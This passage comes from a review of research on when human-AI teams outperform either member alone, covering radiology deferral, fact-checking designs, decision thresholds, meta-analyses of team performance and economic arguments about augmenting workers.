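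Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that none of a set of algorithms can tell apart, and check whether people can. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Across all the X-rays, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms.

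All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung on 148 of the X-rays, or about 30%, so they couldn't separate the healthy patients in this group from the ill ones. The radiologists partly could, and the researchers conclude that they outperformed every algorithm on these X-rays.

That conclusion depends on the measure, a correlation between answers and truth. An algorithm that gives everyone in the group the same answer automatically scores zero. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill and 42 were healthy, so the algorithms were right 106 times. The first radiologist recognised 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones, and so was right 107 times. The other two were right 107 and 97 times. The radiologists did have information that the algorithms lacked, but leaving these X-rays to them would have produced hardly any more correct answers and would mostly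 have replaced false alarms with missed diagnoses.

#### Predicting how a design will perform

Besides deferral, an organisation must decide whether to show people the AI's estimate, and how precisely. There are too many combinations to test each one, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that needs only one experiment.

They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o beside each one. Participants could search the internet, and GPT-4o couldn't. The researchers then measured $V(x)$, the share of statements people judged correctly when the AI gave a probability $x$ that the statement was true. Simply following the AI would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore hand a statement over to a person only if

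$$V(x) > \max(x,\ 1-x)$$

People did better than the AI when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly helped. When it was 24%, people were right 73% of the time, but calling every such statement false would have been right 76% of the time.

The same curve predicts how untested designs will perform. Suppose the AI decides the clear cases and people get the rest without seeing its estimates, knowing only that 57% of the statements they receive are true. The method predicts that they will do as well as people who saw an AI estimate of 57%, who were correct 64% of the time. The table gives some of these predictions for all statements combined.

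| Design | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimates | 73.5% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 75.1% |

In a second experiment, the researchers tested five designs on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best design did better than the AI alone, showing a small amount of complementarity. Almost all of it came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on difficult statements made no detectable difference.

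The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies, so an estimate of 70% must have the same effect as a message meaning "equally likely to be 50% or 90%". This assumption is unlikely to hold when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the fact-checking task, their judgments were only weakly related, with correlations of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The good predictions are therefore encouraging for tasks where the person and the AI share little information. A hospital should be more careful about using the method for radiologists and software that examine the same image.

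### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that an audit can show that people know more than the AI even when nothing they know would change any decision.

For example, an AI estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of a disease, and a doctor's examination will move the estimate to 5% or 35%, with equal chance. The examination is very informative, but it has no value for this decision if doctors treat the disease only when the risk is above 50%, because the patient goes untreated either way.

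Now suppose that doctors treat above 25%. That threshold makes sense if treating an ill patient does three times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. Without the examination, the patient goes untreated. With it, there is a one-in-two chance that the risk rises to 35% and the doctor treats. Counting the harm of one unnecessary treatment as 1, the examination is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (0.35 \times 3 - 0.65 \times 1) = 0.20$$

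per patient. The doctor is equally skilled in both cases, but the examination is worth something only when it can move the patient across the threshold.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had examined for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They calculated the value of each radiologist's opinion at three treatment thresholds.

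| Treat when the risk is above | Combinations in which the radiologist's opinion had any value | Strongest disagreements with the AI that wouldn't change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| 50% | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| 83% | 7 of 25 | 97% |

Every row used the same images, AI and radiologists' opinions. At the 50% threshold, opinions that improved the AI's predictions also tended to improve decisions. When the threshold was 83%, the AI's estimates were so rarely close to it that even a sharp disagreement almost never changed the decision.

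This is useful to a hospital whose staff only have time to check some cases. At the 50% threshold, with time to review one X-ray in ten, choosing those on which a radiologist was most likely to improve the decision gave 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 X-rays. Choosing the X-rays closest to the threshold gave 7.4 more, and choosing at random gave 3.9 more. Checking the cases closest to the treatment threshold, which may not be 50%, is therefore a good simple rule. At the 83% threshold, no method of choosing X-rays helped much.

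These gains were large in good part because the AI was weak. Reviewing half the X-rays added 33 correct decisions per 100, so the AI alone must have been wrong on at least a third of them. The ground truth was also defined as the majority view of the other four radiologists, which probably favoured the human reader.

The objection is sound, but it applies more to the emergency-room audit than to the method of Guo and colleagues, who already measure information by its effect on payoffs and so give no value to knowledge that changes no decision. The audit shows that doctors know something about blood thinners, but a hospital that admits anyone with the slightest risk might gain nothing from that knowledge.

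The objection also has limits. Shah and colleagues assume a fixed list of possible actions with known costs. A doctor who can treat, do nothing or order another scan has more than one threshold, and a change in risk from 20% to 35% may well cross one of them. People who disagree about the costs will also disagree about the thresholds, and so about which patients should get a human check.

### What the tests need, and when to repeat them

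All of these tests need past cases with known correct answers, so they are hard to use for bail decisions, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. They can also mislead if the decision changes the outcome. If admission to hospital prevents a death, the record may make the admission look unnecessary. Alur, Laine and colleagues had some protection against this because a separate specialist usually decided on urgent treatment after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient.

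People must also have made their judgments before they saw the AI's answer. Otherwise an analyst can't tell what they contributed from what they copied. The swapping audit works best when a short list of facts describes each case. With images or long written records, hardly any two cases are similar enough to pair.

A new AI model can make the results out of date. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how their fact-checking design would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. People's advantage on the hard statements had largely disappeared in two years.

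Some results last longer than others. A count of good and bad overrides applies only to one AI system and the people who used it. The emergency-room audit applies to any algorithm that uses the same nine facts, so a better algorithm using those facts wouldn't overturn it, but one that could read the doctor's notes might. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could update their estimate for a new model without recruiting anyone, by running it on the old statements and reusing the curve for human accuracy. This assumes that people are as good at the new model's hard cases as they were at the old one's, which may be too optimistic if only the hardest statements are left.

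People's abilities may also change as they learn where the AI tends to fail, or as they lose practice and become worse at catching its mistakes. An organisation that shows everyone the AI's answer in every case will soon have no recent record of how well its people do without it. To keep such a record, it can have them judge a small random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. It can also test each new model on those cases before putting it into use.

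## Which tasks suit a team

Tests on past cases can show whether a person and an AI system work well together, but an organisation can't test every pairing, so it needs some idea of which tasks to try first. The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled experiments from many fields.

### The meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes (Hedges' g), each the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. This allows comparison between tasks that are scored differently. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

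On average, teams scored 0.64 above people working alone but 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will do. The table shows in which experiments teams did better or worse.

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member |
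|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Human stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Human and AI assigned separate subtasks in advance | +0.22 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The gain for creating content is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although creation tasks did significantly better than decisions. The gain for separate subtasks is based on only four effect sizes from three experiments, and the true figure could be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.87.

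Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks suit teams because they need both insight and routine work. An artist decides what a picture should express, and the software fills in much of the detail. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then chose an answer. But "creation" also covered some fairly ordinary work. The examples in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) include summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat.

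In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone argues that relative strength matters because a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The knee and bowel studies suggested a simpler reason, that overriding the AI worsens results more when the AI is stronger. On either explanation, teams should find it harder to beat their better member as AI improves, because people will be better than the AI at fewer tasks.

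### Do the results hold for current models?

Most of the AI systems in these experiments classified images or predicted a number. People couldn't question them, correct a misunderstanding or ask for another draft, as they can with a language model. The losses may also have been shrinking already. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

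The experiments also gave people little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the published version of the re-analysis described in the opening section, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that a typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along.

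An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents search for new papers and extract the numbers, repeating this as more papers appear. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

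Generative AI has therefore not removed the loss. It is less clear that the loss has grown, because leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20. The estimate of the loss is based on only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, which came from experiments that tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI system from a different developer agreed with 83% of their decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers.

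The update changes which tasks look promising. It links division of labour, in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the task, to better team results relative to the stronger member working alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this link as an idea for future experiments.

Even in the update, most of the models are probably well behind those of late 2026, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear. The best recent counterexample, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), also used an older model. People working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and those who did well questioned the model and checked its answers instead of simply adopting them. People with that skill could therefore gain from working with a model even if teams lose on average.

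### The cases compared

The next table compares the kinds of work in the earlier sections.

| Work | Stronger alone | What the human may know that the AI doesn't | Does the right answer arrive? | Cost of an error | Is the human's job clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | AI | Nothing about the position | Yes | A lost game | Yes |
| Breast screening | Roughly equal | Symptoms the woman reports | Mostly, within about two years | A missed cancer or needless recall | Yes, in the trials |
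| Chest X-rays | AI, against most radiologists | The patient's history | Rarely, so expert opinion stands in | A missed disease or needless treatment | Partly |
| Diagnosis from a written case | Usually AI | Nothing, until the doctor meets the patient | Often | Wrong or late treatment | Often not |
| Bail | Algorithm in one city, perhaps the judge in Dane County | Notes on illness or housing | Only for people released | Needless jail or a new offence | Has authority, but no guide to overriding |
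| Child-protection hotline | Unclear | The new allegation | Partly, through hospital records | An injured child or needless investigation | Yes |
| Forecasting | Roughly equal at the top | Facts that aren't public | Yes, on a known date | Depends on the decision | Yes |
| Consulting | Depends on the task | What the client hasn't written down | Years later, if ever | A bad strategy | Rarely |
| Software | Depends on the task | Unwritten plans and limits | Partly, through tests | Faults and rework | Changing |
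| Mathematical proof | AI on many problems | Why a question matters | Yes, from a proof checker | Wasted computing | Yes |
| Checking AI's answers | Usually AI | What users want, if someone asks them | Only if experts supply it | Training that rewards wrong answers | Yes, in the experiments |
| Watching a test car or missile battery | Untested | The road, or in the battery very little | Yes, but too late | Deaths | No |

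It seems to matter a lot whether the person has information that the machine lacks. The social workers heard an allegation that their algorithm didn't cover, and the better bail judges made good use of notes that theirs didn't take into account. In chess and in written medical cases, the person has no such advantage and has little to contribute when the machine is stronger.

But information alone isn't enough. The weaker judges could read the same notes, and the chest radiologists did better with the patient's history but still misused the AI's predictions. Clear instructions for using the AI probably help. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had instructions for what to do at each risk score, whereas the physicians in the best-known GPT-4 trial got a chatbot and no particular procedure.

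The availability of ground truth and the severity of errors determine how soon an organisation would discover that it had chosen the wrong arrangement, and how much harm it would have done by then. They have less to do with who decides better. OpenAI could try a machine alone on 4,000 mathematics problems and discard the failures, but a court can't do the same with defendants.

The pattern is only suggestive, because researchers studied these dozen kinds of work in different ways. Still, it gives some support to each of the rival proposals for where to use human-AI teams.

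### Information the AI can't reach

The most natural proposal is to form teams where people know something the AI doesn't. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describes similar advice from Rastogi and colleagues. They argue that designers should identify where the gain would come from, such as different information or objectives, rather than assume that combining people and AI will help.

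The main objection is that a person's advantage from what they know may last only until that knowledge is recorded. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) observes that knowledge in someone's head is hard to take from them, but once it is written down and digitised, others can own, transfer and concentrate it.

Knowing something useful also doesn't justify giving a person the final say, because the person can often just tell the AI, as the buyer could with news of a late delivery. The proposal is therefore strongest where someone has to be present to get the information, for example by examining a patient or visiting a family, and where that information is hard to put into words.

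### Creating things and choosing problems

The case for giving creative tasks to human-AI teams has weakened since 2024. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, notes that recent studies found people working with AI did not do significantly better than AI alone. In its own data, GPT-3.5 consistently improved people's creative work, but GPT-4 gave no significant benefit.

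It also found that people using AI produced much less varied ideas than people working without it (g = −0.86), probably because the AI's own ideas lack variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's in all five data sets it examined. Each person may get a better idea with AI while the group ends up with many versions of the same one. This matters much more to a firm looking for an unusual product than to one that just needs a decent press release. The firm looking for a product could have people write down their own ideas before they open the chatbot.

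Choosing which problems to work on looks like a safer task to give to people. Evidence from software and mathematics shows that people still do this, but it doesn't show that they do it better than an AI system would.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that it is sometimes best to leave some tasks solely to people and others solely to AI. The cases within a task can be divided the same way. Dividing cases has some of the best support of any proposal here, because it did better than either people or AI alone in two fact-checking experiments and greatly reduced how much radiologists had to read in breast screening.

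The gains in accuracy were small, though, and they mostly disappeared in the follow-up studies, where the AI was often confidently wrong.

For high-stakes work, Ferrario suggests a much stricter test, comparing the team's results with those of always choosing the better of its members' answers. A team that only picks between those answers can never pass. This seems too strict for most purposes. In the invented example from the opening section, where the ideal is 95, a team that scored 94 would fail even though it beat its better member by nine points.

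Dividing the work between people and AI may be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because people review far fewer cases. They should spend some of the time saved reviewing a random sample of the easy cases, to stay in practice.

### Decisions that need human authority

Some decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant, may need a person however accurate the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare the team with the person alone, since the AI can't be used alone.

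Another reason they give, which doesn't depend on legitimacy, is that a few errors may cost far more than the rest. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, nine costing $1,000 each and one costing $1 million. A reviewer who prevents the $1 million error but introduces 20 more $1,000 errors cuts the total cost from $1,009,000 to $29,000. The number of errors rises from 10 to 29, so an organisation that measured only accuracy would remove this reviewer.

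The strongest objection is that the extra errors harm other people. A patient who gets the wrong treatment, or the victim of a crime by someone a judge wrongly released, didn't agree to trade accuracy for a human decision. As with the bail judges, anyone who defends the human role should be willing to state how much harm those errors cause.

### The economists' case for extending workers

Economists prefer collaboration for a different reason, its effect on who benefits from AI. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people make workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power in the labour market and in politics. He argues that workers remain indispensable, and can insist on a share of the gains, when machines let them do new things instead.

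He adds that imitation also creates less value. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, from herding sheep to making pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make the idea more precise with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

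- One directs an untrained person through every repair. It makes the mechanics' training worthless, so their pay falls.
- Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. Most of them gain, but experienced mechanics may face more competition from novices.
- A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts. Hardly anyone loses work to them.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology. They consider only the kind that creates new tasks for people, like the spacecraft tool, unambiguously good for workers. They think companies invest too little in this kind, partly because companies expect higher returns from automation.

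The economist Joshua Gans finds the definition paradoxical. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill also lowers the price of that skill. Universal education did this to literacy, yet people don't generally consider it bad for workers. Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a tool's effects well enough to know which tools to promote.

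Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one task can make people better at others, and that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks the machine takes over. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and under-tested, and asks why critics don't instead question the economic system that concentrates the gains.

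These objections make it hard to tell in advance which technologies are good and which are bad. They don't refute the worry about bargaining power, which could be justified even if every AI system made better decisions than the person it replaced. But a government that shares this worry might do better to address it through taxes or employment law than by keeping people involved in decisions they make worse.

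Acemoglu and colleagues also claim that an AI collaborator doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as a machine working alone. They compare AI to a stethoscope, which helps a doctor without being infallible. The comparison fits tools that, like a stethoscope, give people something new to interpret, as the quotations did for the fact-checkers. It fits less well when an AI gives a verdict, because the verdict can replace a correct judgment with a wrong one, as happened to the consultants with the brand case.

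### If the human advantage is short-lived

Every performance argument for teams depends on people continuing to add something. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said software engineering is in a "centaur phase" like the one in chess, and that it may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. His company sells the systems that would end the phase, but his prediction is plausible because people's estimated advantage in the Wikipedia fact-checking task shrank quickly.

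Work in which the AI lacks some of the information may change more slowly than chess did. Nobody knows how much more slowly, and it probably varies between firms.

A brief advantage can still be worth using. If a team makes better diagnoses for three years, patients benefit during that time. But the prediction is a reason to avoid commitments that would be hard to undo, such as a law requiring a particular form of teamwork or a ten-year training programme built around one model's weaknesses. Removing people can also be hard to undo, because their skills fade and the organisation loses its record of how well they did.

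### Choosing where to start

In MIT Sloan's article, Vaccaro advises organisations to run randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, begin with a simple workflow and adjust it as results come in. The table lists suggested starting points based on the evidence above.

| Situation | Where to start | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is better on every identifiable kind of case, and people have nothing to add | AI alone, with regular audits | New kinds of case appear |
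| People are better, and the AI seldom corrects their mistakes | People alone | A new model or source of data arrives |
| Each is better on cases that someone can identify beforehand | Divide the cases | The AI improves on the cases people handle |
| People have important information that nobody can easily record | People decide, with evidence from the AI | Somebody finds a way to record it |
| The decision needs a person's authority | A person with enough time, information and power to disagree | The price in errors becomes too high |
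| Nobody has tested the alternatives | Keep the present arrangement and run the AI in the background, without showing its answers | There are enough outcomes to compare |

Running an AI in the background costs little and produces the separate records of human and AI judgments that the tests in the previous section require. But it can't show how people would respond to the AI's advice, so an organisation that wants a team would still need to run a trial.

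### Complementarity as evidence

The discussion so far has mostly been about whether a team outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, but Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating this as the goal. A patient diagnosed by a doctor using AI wants to know whether to believe the diagnosis, and that depends on whether the process behind it is reliable. A record of outperforming both the doctor and the AI is good evidence of reliability, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

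It isn't necessary because a doctor who always accepted a perfect AI's answers would be right every time, even though no team can beat a perfect AI. It isn't sufficient because two unreliable members can also achieve it, as the opening section noted. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore consider other evidence, such as whether the system predicts the right thing, whether anyone has tested it on similar patients, how the users trained, and who monitors errors after an update.

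They also ask whether a gain is worth its cost. Let $\Delta$ be the reduction in errors compared with the better member, and $c$ the cost of the collaboration. The gain is efficient if

$$\frac{\Delta}{c} > \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution will accept. Suppose an AI alone makes 15 errors in 100 cases, and a team makes 13 after a person spends five minutes on each case. That is 500 minutes for two fewer errors, or 250 minutes each. An institution willing to spend at most 120 minutes per error would reject this team. If the person could prevent the same two errors by reviewing only the 25 cases on which the AI was least sure, the cost would fall to about 63 minutes each, and the institution would accept it.

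Their example is a forensic laboratory that compares voices in recorded robbery calls with those of suspects. The examiner and the software tool are both reliable and usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly. But the examiner must document every extra check well enough to defend it in court, which delays hearings. The laboratory does better to rely instead on peer review, regular tests of its staff and strict rules about which recordings the tool can handle.

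Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement. A firm could meet such a rule with a tiny gain on one set of cases while neglecting everything else that makes a process reliable. The advice is sensible, and following it would also protect good arrangements in which the AI or the person works alone.

An organisation could use the longer list of evidence to excuse a team that performs badly. Training certificates and monitoring plans are easier to produce than a correct diagnosis, and Green complained that officials settle for the appearance of human oversight. The team's performance is worth comparing with that of each member working alone, even if the team isn't meant to beat both, because that comparison is harder to fake.
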